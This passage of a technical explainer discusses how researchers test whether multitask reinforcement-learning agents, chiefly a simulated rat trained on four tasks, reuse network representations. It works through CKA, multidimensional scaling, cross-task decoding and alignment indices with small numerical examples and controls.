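# Whether reinforcement-learning agents reuse network representations for behaviours shared across tasks

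## What it means for a network to reuse a behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. Training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. When an agent learns several tasks, the same movements tend to appear in more than one of them. For example, a simulated animal may run to get across a gap and also run to look for food. Researchers examine such an agent's neural network to find out whether it produces the running in the same way in both tasks or has, in effect, learned to run separately for each.

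Neuroscientists ask the same question about animals, since a mammal uses one nervous system for nearly everything it does. Artificial networks are easier to study in that a researcher can record the activity of every unit, inspect every connection and switch off any part.

### One agent, two tasks

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) trained a single network to control a simulated rat in four tasks, where a *task* is a setting plus a rule for giving *reward*. In one task, the rat runs down a corridor, jumping the gaps in its floor, and earns reward for travelling at a target speed. In another, it searches a maze for blue orbs and earns reward only when it collects one. Neither rule specifies running, but the rat runs in both tasks because running helps it earn reward.

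At every time step, the network receives a small camera image and body signals, such as joint angles and touch on the paws. It then outputs an action that moves a body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The rule that turns inputs into actions is called the *policy*. The input includes no task label, so the policy has to distinguish a corridor from a maze using the camera image.

Reward often arrives well after the action that earned it, because an orb may lie many strides and a few turns away. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, that learning from reward is particularly useful for problems of this kind. To handle the delay, many agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates the total reward still to come from the present situation: r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …, where r(t) is the reward at time t and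 the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less. In *actor-critic* training, the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. Suppose the critic estimates 3 units of future reward and the rat goes on to collect 5. Training then makes the rat's actions more likely and raises the critic's estimate. If the rat had collected 1, both changes would be reversed.

Between input and output sit layers of *units*, each of which holds one number, its activity. In a *recurrent layer* the units also receive the layer's own activity from the moment before, so the layer has a memory. The simplest version is

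h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b),

where x(t) is the input, W and U are tables of connection weights, b is a set of offsets and f is a function that bends or caps each unit's activity. The simulated rat's network uses a more elaborate version with gates, the LSTM. The list h(t) is the *population vector*. For a layer of 128 units it has 128 entries, and one can picture it as a point in a space with 128 axes and a stride as a path through that space. Once training ends the weights stay put, while the population vector goes on changing from moment to moment.

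### What two tasks can have in common

A *sub-behaviour* is a recognisable piece of behaviour, such as running, rearing or spinning, that can occur within several tasks. *Task overlap* is how much two tasks have in common in a specified respect. The corridor and the maze overlap in behaviours, since both involve running. Their inputs partly overlap, because a galloping rat receives much the same signals from its joints in both places but different ones from its camera. Their rewards hardly overlap, since the rat is rewarded for speed in the corridor and for orbs in the maze. Tasks can also be compared by the computations they require, such as judging the distance to an edge or keeping track of which passages are still to search.

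Experimenters can vary these kinds of overlap separately. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to judge the colour of an object and answer with an eye movement along one diagonal of the screen. Another task required the same colour judgement but used the other diagonal for answers, and a third required a shape judgement but used the same diagonal as the first. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) gave artificial networks two tasks that had identical stimuli and required remembering a direction, but the correct answer was the remembered direction in one task and the opposite direction in the other.

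Overlap in the computation that tasks require is the hardest kind to judge from outside. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks each learned five tasks that all involved choosing between options. Four of the tasks produced activity along largely the same directions, but the task that needed working memory produced activity nearly at right angles to the rest. Movement can hide such differences too. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) had monkeys push on a fixed handle, always in the same direction, to make an icon follow a moving path. A monkey could correct its errors as they appeared when the path changed slowly, but had to anticipate when it changed fast. Activity in the motor cortex could differ greatly between slow and fast paths even when the force was the same.

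That result is a reason for caution in treating the rat's running as one behaviour. A rat galloping towards a gap has to time a jump, which it does not have to do when galloping along a maze passage. If the network's activity differs between the two cases, the task may be the cause, or "running" may be a single label for two computations.

### Four senses of reuse

It is tempting to say that a single network for all tasks settles the matter, because the same weights are present whatever the rat is doing. It does not. Suppose that f cuts activity off at zero, and that the view of the corridor keeps half the layer silent while the view of the maze keeps the other half silent. A connection from a silent unit passes nothing on. The table W then contains two networks that never work at the same time, and the rat could have learned to run once in each. So "reuse" needs a more exact meaning, and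 there are at least four candidates:

- **Same weights.** The connections that the network needs for running in the corridor are the ones it needs for running in the maze.
- **Same units.** The same units take part in the running in both tasks.
- **Same activity directions.** The population vector varies along the same directions in its space, that is, in the same *subspace*.
- **Same dynamics.** Activity develops over time by the same pattern, for instance by settling into the same kind of stable state or by circling at the same rate.

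In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested the reuse of weights in a very simple case. They trained one network to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. Then they froze the weights and trained a mask that kept or deleted each connection, with a penalty for keeping too many, until only the connections needed for a + b were left. Finally, they inverted the mask, which deleted those connections and kept all the others. In a recurrent network, accuracy on a + b fell to 2 per cent, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 100 per cent. In a network without recurrence, the figures were 20 and 94 per cent. Both networks had learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing the same weights.

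The separate inputs and outputs put little pressure on these networks to share. Csordás and colleagues compared them with networks that added or multiplied through one common set of inputs and outputs, and concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. Every task drives the rat's same legs and receives the same signals back from them, so if this finding carries over to a simulated body, the rat's network should be under some pressure to share near the muscles, though the camera image adds no such pressure.

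Two tasks can share units without sharing weights. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, which carry a signal but do not compute it. For example, a unit that triggers a stride might activate through one connection when the agent sees a gap and through another when it sees an orb.

Two tasks can also use the same units but represent a behaviour along different directions. Suppose a layer has two units, with each unit's activity measured relative to its average. Running in the corridor raises both, giving the population vector (1, 1), while running in the maze raises one and lowers the other, giving (1, −1). Both units take part equally in both tasks, but the two vectors are at right angles. A later layer that adds the two activities would respond in the corridor but not in the maze.

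Counting the units that two tasks share can suggest reuse where there is none. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) examined networks trained on two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for a double dissociation, in which one intervention breaks only the first task and another breaks only the second. In networks whose units could take negative values and levelled off at both extremes, most units contributed to both tasks, and silencing chosen units gave a separation score of 0.00. They then searched for a rotation of the axes of the activity space that would assign some directions to each task, and zeroed one set of directions at a time. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed directions that were not at right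 angles.

A network can use the same weights for different behaviours even when its activity for each behaviour lies in largely different directions. In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026) trained a network to move a simulated arm with six muscles. Every movement used the same recurrent core, and the network selected among ten small add-on modules that altered the core's activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activity subspaces for different movements overlapped by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.69 in a network that had no modules and instead received a label for the current task. The modules have their own weights, so different movements did not necessarily share every weight.

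Dynamics can stay the same while the directions that activity occupies change, and vice versa. Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for a recurring pattern of dynamics that carries out one computation. Their best-known example is a ring attractor, a ring of states into which activity settles. Activity stays where the stimulus left it on the ring, so the ring can store the stimulus's direction. While the network waited, the ring lay in directions that had no effect on the output. When the signal to respond came, the ring tilted into directions that did. Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from "wait" to "respond" in small steps and found a ring at every step, which is good evidence that it was the same ring throughout. Kumar and colleagues found a similar combination across movements, where a clockwise circle and one version of a figure of eight had nearly identical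 dynamics in largely separate subspaces. Conversely, activity could circle clockwise through a plane in one task and anticlockwise through the same plane in another, which would make the directions identical but the dynamics opposed.

If a connection matters in two tasks, the units at its sending end must be active in both. Likewise, if activity in both tasks lies along the same direction, it must involve the same units. But two tasks can use the same units without sharing connections or directions of activity, so evidence about units is the weakest of the four kinds.

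### Two extreme hypotheses

At one extreme, the network has a *separate solution for each task*, with one way of running for the corridor and another for the maze. The two gaits resemble each other because the body and the ground are the same in both tasks. At the other extreme, the network has a *common repertoire selected by context*, with one way of running, one way of turning and so on, and a signal that identifies the situation and selects the sub-behaviour that suits it.

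The two hypotheses predict different patterns of network activity. If the agent learns a separate solution for each task, the population vector during a stride in the corridor should resemble the vector during a stride in the maze no more than it resembles the vector for an unrelated movement. If the agent uses a common repertoire, the two strides should produce similar activity in whatever part of the network drives the muscles, and the difference between tasks should appear in the signal that selects the behaviour.

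The two hypotheses also predict different effects of silencing parts of the network. If the solutions are separate, silencing some units or directions should stop the rat from running in the corridor but not in the maze, and silencing others should do the opposite. If the tasks share a repertoire, any silencing that stops the rat from running in one task should also stop it in the other, but may leave turning and rearing intact. If the signal that selects behaviours is damaged, the rat should still run well, but at the wrong moment or towards the wrong place.

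Agents that learn each task separately and agents that share behaviours across tasks should differ most on a new task made up of familiar movements. An agent with separate solutions has to relearn running, though this need not disturb the old tasks. An agent with shared behaviours only has to learn when to use them, so it should learn the task quickly, but any change to how it runs affects every task that includes running.

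A real network probably doesn't sit at either extreme, and different parts of it may lean different ways. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* reports that when monkeys performed several kinds of locomotion, activity in the premotor cortex lay mainly in directions that depended on the task. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, and to a lesser extent in the primary motor cortex, lay mainly in directions that stayed the same across tasks.

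Accounts of a common repertoire also differ on what it contains. Amematsro and colleagues contrast two views of motor cortex, both of which involve reuse. On one view, a small, fixed set of activity patterns serves every movement. On the other, the cortex has a large stock of "subskills", each with its own directions in neural activity space, which become active only when a particular computation is needed. The second view predicts different activity for identical movements, so such differences alone are not evidence of separate solutions. Researchers can distinguish reused subskills from separate solutions by testing whether the same activity returns when a different task requires the same computation.

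### Old movements, new goals

*Behavioural flexibility* here means the use of old movements for new goals. Lazzari and Saxena (2025) note in *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement* that humans and other animals quickly adapt an existing repertoire of actions to new settings. Merel and colleagues saw a form of flexibility in their simulated rat because it adapted similar movements to different tasks. This observation is compatible with either hypothesis because it describes only behaviour. On tasks it has already mastered, a rat with two separate representations of running would look just as flexible as a rat that reused a single one.

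The difference should appear when the agent learns its next task. Tafazoli and colleagues make the usual argument that an agent can switch between tasks easily and learn new ones quickly if it builds them from shared parts. The evidence for movement is still limited. In late 2025, Almani and colleagues noted that motor models trained on several tasks were generally lacking, and named the simulated rat as the only exception.

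Kumar and colleagues have since tested this directly. They froze both of their arm networks and asked each to trace a new shape made of familiar pieces by learning only which modules or task labels to switch on at each moment. The network with modules, whose movements occupied separate subspaces, ended with roughly a seventh of the error of the other network, whose activity overlapped heavily. They say more targeted interventions are needed to establish which feature of the network made the transfer possible, but the result at least makes it unsafe to treat overlap in activity as a measure of flexibility.

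## How shared representations are measured

The usual way to measure overlap in activity is *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. Researchers measure how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of behaviours in one task, do the same for another task, and compare the two sets of similarities. A match does not prove reuse, because two entirely different sets of units can produce it. Other methods test more directly whether two tasks use the same directions of activity.

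### From movement to similarity matrices

Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials of each task for each version of their network. They logged the activity of the recurrent units along with the rat's joint angles, forces and sensory inputs.

Merel and colleagues then had to divide the behaviour into separate items. In a vision experiment each picture is one item, but a rat slows down, turns and rears in one continuous movement. They used *k-means clustering*, which places k centres among the recorded moments, assigns each moment to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its moments, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. They set k to 50 and ran the procedure separately on eight descriptions of the movement, including joint angles, actuator forces and slower patterns of motion. The choice of 50 matters because a much smaller number might put a trot and a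 gallop together, while a much larger one might split a single stride into many phases.

A comparison of the corridor and the maze includes only the behaviour categories that occur in both tasks. For each category, the researcher averages the population vector over all its moments in the corridor and, separately, over all its moments in the maze. The averages form two tables, X for the corridor and Y for the maze, with one row per category and one column per unit.

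Averaging reduces noise but removes information about timing. Activity that rotates clockwise in one task and counterclockwise in the other can have the same average over a whole stride. Tests on averages therefore give much more evidence about shared units and directions than about shared dynamics.

Next, the researcher centres each column by subtracting the unit's average across the behaviours in that task. The *similarity matrix* XXᵀ holds one number for every pair of behaviours, calculated by multiplying their two population vectors unit by unit and adding the products. The number is positive if both behaviours shift the layer's activity away from its average in a similar direction, negative if they shift it in opposite directions, and zero if the directions are at right angles. The maze has its own matrix, YYᵀ, of the same size.

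### Comparing the matrices

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, as a score for comparing two such matrices. Its standard linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the columns of X and Y are centred and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator seems to compare units, because YᵀX pairs every unit in one table with every unit in the other. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that it equals another sum: multiply each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of YYᵀ and add up the products. The denominator cancels the overall scale, so doubling all the activity in one task changes nothing. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two similarity matrices are proportional.

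Here is a small example. A layer has four units, and the rat runs, turns and rears in both tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Running | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Turning | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Rearing | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |

The columns already average zero. In both tasks, running and turning each have a self-similarity of 1, and rearing has a self-similarity of 2. Running and turning have a similarity of 0 with each other, and rearing has a similarity of −1 with each of them. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tasks' similarity matrices. The self-similarities contribute 1 + 1 + 4, and rearing's similarities with running and turning contribute another 4 because each pair appears twice, which makes 10. The denominator is √10 × √10, also 10. CKA is therefore 1 even though no unit is active in both tasks, so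 a rat with this layer could have learned to run separately for each task.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare separate networks, where unit 7 in one has no particular counterpart in the other, so they chose a score, CKA, that stays the same when the axes of either network rotate. To check it, they trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starting points and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, the most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3 per cent of the time, against 45.4 per cent for linear regression, the best alternative outside the CKA family.

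When one layer is compared across two tasks, though, unit 7 is the same unit in both. CKA discards the identity of each unit, which is the information that bears on reuse. It matched up the layers of the ten image networks even though they shared no units. CKA might well also find similarity between two ways of running that were learned separately but fitted to the same body and ground.

The appendix of Merel and colleagues gives the formula's numerator as ‖XYᵀ‖, with the transposes swapped and the square missing. This is probably a notation error, since they also say that rotation does not affect the score and equate the numerator with the product of the two similarity matrices, both of which are true of the standard form. Without the square, doubling the activity in one task would halve the score. With the square restored but the transposes still swapped, the formula would measure whether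 the two tasks use the same directions, and the example above would score 0 instead of 1.

### Maps of population vectors

*Multidimensional scaling*, or MDS, turns the same kind of data into a picture. It starts from the distance between every pair of population vectors, from both tasks together, and places one point for each vector on a flat map so that distances on the map approximate the original ones. *Stress* measures how badly the map fits. One common version is

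stress = √( Σ(d − m)² / Σd² ),

where d is the original distance between two vectors, m is their distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 means a perfect map. Some forms of MDS shift the points around until the stress is as low as possible. Classical MDS, the simplest form, keeps the two directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest.

If task B instead uses the same vectors as task A plus a constant (0, 0, 5, 0), running becomes (1, 0, 5, 0), turning (0, 1, 5, 0) and rearing (−1, −1, 5, 0). The behaviours differ along the same directions in both tasks. But running in task A is now 5 units away from running in task B, while no two behaviours within a task are more than about 2.2 apart. The map therefore shows a separate cluster for each task, which could wrongly suggest that the network represents the behaviours separately. CKA is again 1, because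 centring removes the constant, but this time the directions really do match.

The constant on unit 3 might even be the signal that selects behaviours from a shared repertoire. Separate clusters, like those Merel and colleagues found in one part of their rat's network, are therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

The map can also make tasks appear to share units when they share none. When the tasks use entirely separate units, as in the table above, both clusters are centred at zero and overlap. On a classical map, running in task A lands 1.0 away from running in task B but 2.1 away from rearing in task A.

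A flat map also has only two dimensions. With the constant added, classical MDS uses one for the difference between the tasks and the other for the contrast between rearing and the remaining two behaviours. Running and turning then land on the same point within each task, although their vectors are 1.4 apart. The stress is 0.12. In a layer of 128 units, far more differences can be lost. Classical MDS can shrink distances but never increase them, so clusters that are apart on the map are also apart in the full space, but clusters that overlap on the map may be well apart too. Merel and colleagues give no stress value for their maps, so it is unclear how much of the structure two dimensions captured.

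### Testing for common directions

*Cross-task decoding* tests more directly whether a network represents a behaviour the same way in two tasks. A decoder is a simple classifier that predicts the behaviour from the population vector. The researcher trains it on one task and tests it on the other without retraining. If it still works, the two tasks share at least some of the directions that distinguish the behaviours.

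The examples need only a very simple decoder, which stores the average vector for each behaviour in task A and gives any new vector the label of the nearest average. When task B adds the constant to unit 3, the decoder labels all three behaviours correctly, because the constant adds the same amount to every squared distance. When task B uses separate units, every task B vector is equally far from the task A averages for running and turning, and further from the average for rearing. The decoder therefore chooses randomly between running and turning, and is right one time in three on average, which is chance level.

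However, the decoder can fail even when the tasks share a representation. If the constant of 5 is added to unit 1 instead of unit 3, the decoder labels everything in task B as running, even though the directions are the same. Subtracting each task's average activity before decoding solves this.

Successful decoding also needs careful interpretation, because a decoder may pick up something that is only correlated with the variable of interest. Tafazoli and colleagues designed their monkey experiment to guard against this. A decoder trained to tell red from green in one task worked in another task where the monkeys answered with different eye movements, so it could not have been relying on the eye movement. Decoders have to be tested across tasks because training and testing on the same task gives no evidence about reuse. In the striatum, one of the regions they recorded, the colour category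 could be decoded within a task, but a decoder trained on one task did not work on the other.

*Shared-variance measures* put a number on how many directions two tasks have in common. The researcher finds the d directions along which activity varies most in task A and measures how much of task B's variance lies along them. Dividing by the most that any d directions could capture in task B gives a score between 0 and 1, often called the alignment index:

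index = Tr(DᵀCD) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Here the columns of D are the d directions from task A, C is the covariance matrix of the units in task B, λ₁ to λ_d are the d largest variances along the principal directions of C, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With d = 2, the index is 0 for the separate units and 1 for the added constant. If task B places the pattern on units 1 and 3, so that the tasks share one unit, it is 0.5.

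*Principal angles* describe the same relation in more detail. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one task's subspace and a direction in the other's. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. If units 1 and 2 span one task's subspace and units 1 and 3 span the other's, the angles are 0° and 90°.

Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets of ten directions in a layer of 128 units have an average overlap of 10/128, or about 0.08. The index also depends on the number of directions, d, so careful researchers try several values.

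The index can be high even when the directions represent different behaviours in the two tasks. Suppose task B reuses task A's three vectors, but with the turning vector for running, the rearing vector for turning and the running vector for rearing. The variance lies in the same plane, so the index is 1, but the decoder gets every behaviour wrong. The table below gives the results for all four arrangements.

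| How task B represents the behaviours | CKA | Flat map | Decoder trained on task A | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern on units 3 and 4 | 1 | Tasks overlap | 33% (chance) | 0 |
| Task A's vectors plus 5 on unit 3 | 1 | Two clusters | 100% | 1 |
| Same pattern on units 1 and 3 | 1 | Tasks overlap | 83% | 0.5 |
| Task A's vectors, assigned differently | 0.7 | Tasks overlap | 0% | 1 |

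CKA shows whether the behaviours are related to one another in the same way in both tasks, which is necessary for some kinds of reuse but not sufficient for any. A map shows whether the tasks occupy different regions of activity space, but it reveals little about how the layer distinguishes behaviours within each region. Decoding and shared variance test for directions common to both tasks. They work best together, because decoding checks what the directions represent and shared variance measures how much of the activity they account for.

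None of the four methods tests whether the tasks use the same weights. Even when activity is identical, it can affect the output through different causal routes, which only intervention can reveal.

### Few behaviours, high scores

With only three behaviours, the CKA of 1 in the worked example is unsurprising. The three rows of task A can be matched with the three rows of task B in six ways. Two of these matchings give a CKA of 1 and the other four give 0.7, so the average for a random matching is 0.8.

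For any two centred tables with n behaviours, the average over all possible matchings is

√(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1),

where D is the effective number of dimensions along which activity varies. To calculate it, add up the variances along all the principal directions, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. D is 5 when activity varies equally along five directions and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. In the example D is 1.6, and 1.6/2 gives the 0.8. Chance scores are therefore high when there are few behaviours and activity varies in many ways.

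Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the CKA expected by chance between two tables of unrelated random numbers. For 128 units, it is about 0.72 with 50 shared behaviours and 0.86 with 20. Real activity usually varies along fewer directions than random numbers do, which lowers the chance level. With five effective dimensions, it would be only 0.10 for 50 behaviours and 0.26 for 20. A cross-task CKA of 0.7 could therefore be strong evidence of similarity or no evidence, depending on quantities that papers often don't report. Chance levels also differ between pairs of tasks with different numbers of shared behaviours, so ranking the pairs by raw CKA is unreliable.

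Murphy and colleagues showed that the problem affects real recordings. They compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures, then shuffled the scans so they no longer matched the pictures. The ordinary CKA score barely fell, and for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields it did not fall at all. They recommend a *debiased* CKA, which leaves out each item's similarity with itself and adjusts the centring to compensate. It stayed near zero for random and shuffled data, and gave small positive scores for the unshuffled brain scans.

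Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the usual debiasing correction for a small number of stimuli gives scores that are too low when the researcher records only some of the neurons. By their formula, two perfectly aligned populations whose activity varies along 100 dimensions would score only about 0.5 if the experimenter recorded 100 neurons from each. They offer an estimator that corrects for limited sampling of both stimuli and neurons. A researcher who records every unit in an artificial layer avoids the problem for that layer, but it still affects any comparison between a network and a brain.

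Fifty behaviours is also a small number by the standards of the field. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable only at around 10,000 images. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because an average over thousands of moments is less noisy than a response to a single image, but 50 categories is still a small sample of what a rat can do.

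### What else can move the score

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squaring in the formula. Suppose that running speed accounts for a variance of 10 in each task and the choice of leading leg for a variance of 1. If the representations of speed match perfectly across the tasks and those of the leg are uncorrelated, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, even though the choice of leg may be what matters for timing a jump.

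Extreme items can dominate the score for the same reason. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, 2022) took two clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one a short way without changing anything inside either cloud. CKA between the original and altered data soon dropped below 0.2. Moving a single image's representation far enough from the other 10,000 also lowered the score sharply. In a behavioural recording, a rare category such as falling over could have this effect if it produces extreme activity in one task. If it produces extreme activity in both tasks, it can raise the score and hide differences in the rest of the data.

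Davari and colleagues retrained an image network so that its layers had very high or very low CKA with one another while its outputs stayed nearly the same. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent after retraining for high CKA and 85.4 per cent after retraining for low CKA. A large difference in CKA therefore need not correspond to any difference in what a network can do. The result doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim at a CKA score.

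Other work has added ways for the score to fall when little of substance has changed:

- *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.
- *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can be enough to drive it towards zero. A hundred copies of a unit that signals speed add no information, but they tilt the whole score towards speed.
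- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can come close to zero even when two representations rank all the distances between items in the same order.

CKA alone therefore cannot prove either that an agent reuses representations across tasks or that it has learned separate solutions. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result in terms of the kind of similarity it measures.

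### Controls

An untrained network shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the wiring alone. This baseline matters a great deal for movement, because even random weights turn similar body signals into similar activity. Because an untrained rat does not gallop, the researcher has to replay the trained rat's recorded inputs through the untrained network. Results from image networks are mixed, so the baseline has to come from the network under study. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that untrained networks were much less similar to them. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a trained and an untrained network, although their features were very different.

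*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a way to use shuffling to correct any similarity score for chance. To apply it to behaviours, the researcher keeps the rows of X in place, shuffles the rows of Y and recomputes the score, repeating this 200 times. The 200 shuffled scores and the real score are then sorted from lowest to highest, and the 191st becomes the threshold τ, which corresponds to a 5 per cent error rate. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. For example, a CKA of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.20. If the researcher reports only the best match among several pairs of layers, every shuffle has to repeat that search, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

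Gröger and colleagues applied calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, where earlier work had found that more capable models had more similar representations. Calibration reduced the correlation between capability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different measure, which counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. This measure's chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items but not on the number of units, so it is useful alongside CKA for wide layers.

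Gröger and colleagues caution that shuffles need to be restricted when samples fall into groups, as behaviours do. For example, ten of the 50 categories might all be phases of a gallop. A full shuffle mixes these ten with the other categories, so a layer that only separates running from rearing would score above chance. Shuffling only among the running categories tests whether finer distinctions also carry over from one task to the other. Merel and colleagues report neither a shuffled nor an untrained baseline for their comparisons between tasks.

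A ceiling is the highest score the available data allow. Researchers can estimate it by comparing one population's responses to two repeats of the same stimuli, a comparison Chun and colleagues list among the uses of CKA. For the rat, the researcher would split the corridor trials into halves, compute a table for each half and compare the two tables. A cross-task score of 0.60 is close to the ceiling if two halves of the same task score 0.65, but far below it if they score 0.98. Decoding and shared-variance measures need the same kind of ceiling.

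The last control is to match the inputs. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of models that estimate pulse from video, compared one model's activity on two datasets and warns that the similarity score may partly reflect incidental mismatches between them. Likewise, if the rat gallops faster in the corridor than in the maze, the average vectors for galloping will differ even if the network produces both gallops in the same way. The researcher can restrict the comparison to moments with similar speed, posture and paw contact. Another option, which Gröger and colleagues mention, is to use regression to remove the part of the similarity that the inputs explain.

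In a simulation, the researcher can run a stricter test by feeding the network the same sequence of body signals twice, once with camera images from the corridor and once with images from the maze. Any difference in activity must come from the images, including what the network remembers of them. The images have to differ because the network receives no task label.

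## One simulated rat, four tasks

Merel and colleagues describe two classes of representation in their simulated rat's network. One encodes "task-specific behavioral strategies" and the other "task-invariant behavioral kinematics", patterns of movement that the network represents in much the same way across tasks. Their evidence comes mostly from recordings of the trained network, but several features of the network's design could produce similar recordings without any learned reuse.

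### The body and the tasks

Merel and colleagues built the rat in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using weights and lengths they measured in laboratory rats. The tail, spine and neck each contain several joints. Simulated tendons move these joints together, so the network controls 38 degrees of freedom instead of one for every joint.

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues have since refined this body. Their paper, *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), describes the original as controlled through joint positions. The network sets a target position q* for each degree of freedom, and the joint acts like a spring of fixed stiffness k, producing a torque of roughly k(q* − q) at its current position q. The same command therefore produces different torques at different joint positions.

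A camera on the rat's head supplies a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. The body signals include the angle and speed of every joint, the positions of the head and paws relative to the pelvis, touch in the paws, which way is up, and the body's velocity, acceleration and rotation. The rat has no hearing, smell or whiskers.

| Task | What the rat has to do | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps run | Run along a corridor and jump the gaps in its floor | Travelling at a target speed |
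| Maze forage | Find blue orbs in a maze | Each orb collected |
| Bowl escape | Cross hilly ground to get out of a bowl | Distance from the centre of the bowl |
| Two-tap | Touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later | The first touch, and the second if it is within 100 milliseconds of the right time |

In the two-tap task, a badly timed second touch leads to a time-out. EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion*, the documentation for a faster implementation of the released tasks, lists a control step of 0.02 seconds, so the rat takes 50 actions per second and has to make the second touch between 35 and 45 actions after the first. The rat gets no input showing how much time has passed, so it has to keep track through the network's memory or through a movement that takes about the right time.

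The rewards don't specify which movements to use, and different training runs produced different solutions. Merel and colleagues found that two of their trained rats used stereotyped movements, such as rears and spinning jumps, to reach the orb. The overlap in behaviours between two tasks can therefore vary between *seeds*, which are training runs from different random starting points.

The tasks also share inputs to different degrees. The maze and the two-tap field both contain orbs, while the bowl has slopes that the rat can feel as well as see. Merel and colleagues gave the network no task label and say it had to infer the task from visual input, but in the bowl the signal for which way is up would also help identify the task.

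### The core and the policy layers

One small network condenses the camera image into a list of features, and another does the same for the body signals. Both lists go into the *core*, a recurrent layer that learns to predict future reward. The core's output goes to the *policy layers*, a stack of one to three recurrent layers that produce the action. The policy layers also receive the body signals and the condensed features directly. Each recurrent layer has 128 units.

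The core and the policy layers learn from different errors. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which starts from an error at the output and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. In the rat, errors in predicting reward adjust the core. The signal that improves the rat's actions adjusts the policy layers, which receive activity from the core, but Merel and colleagues block that signal from passing back into the core.

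This arrangement avoids a familiar conflict between actor and critic. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an actor needs features for choosing actions, while a critic needs features for predicting reward. If the two share a representation and the critic's training dominates, the representation may predict reward well but be poor for improving the policy. Merel and colleagues' design trains the core only to predict reward, and the policy layers can get whatever else they need through the shortcuts and their own memory.

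The network was trained on all four tasks in the same run, and bowl escape was the hardest to learn. Merel and colleagues therefore trained a separate expert network on bowl escape alone, then used *kickstarting*, which adds a loss term that moves the main network's actions towards the expert's during that task. They gave the term a small coefficient, 0.001 or 0.005, and found that the network then learned to solve all four tasks with more of the random seeds.

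Kickstarting also makes the rat's training on bowl escape different from its training on the other tasks. Some of its habits in the bowl may come from the expert network, which was never trained to run down a corridor or search a maze. If the rat's network shares fewer representations between bowl escape and the other tasks, the expert's influence is one possible reason.

### Describing what the rat does

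Merel and colleagues first described the rat's posture at each moment with 30 numbers. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most, to reduce the joint angles to 15 numbers and the joint positions to another 15.

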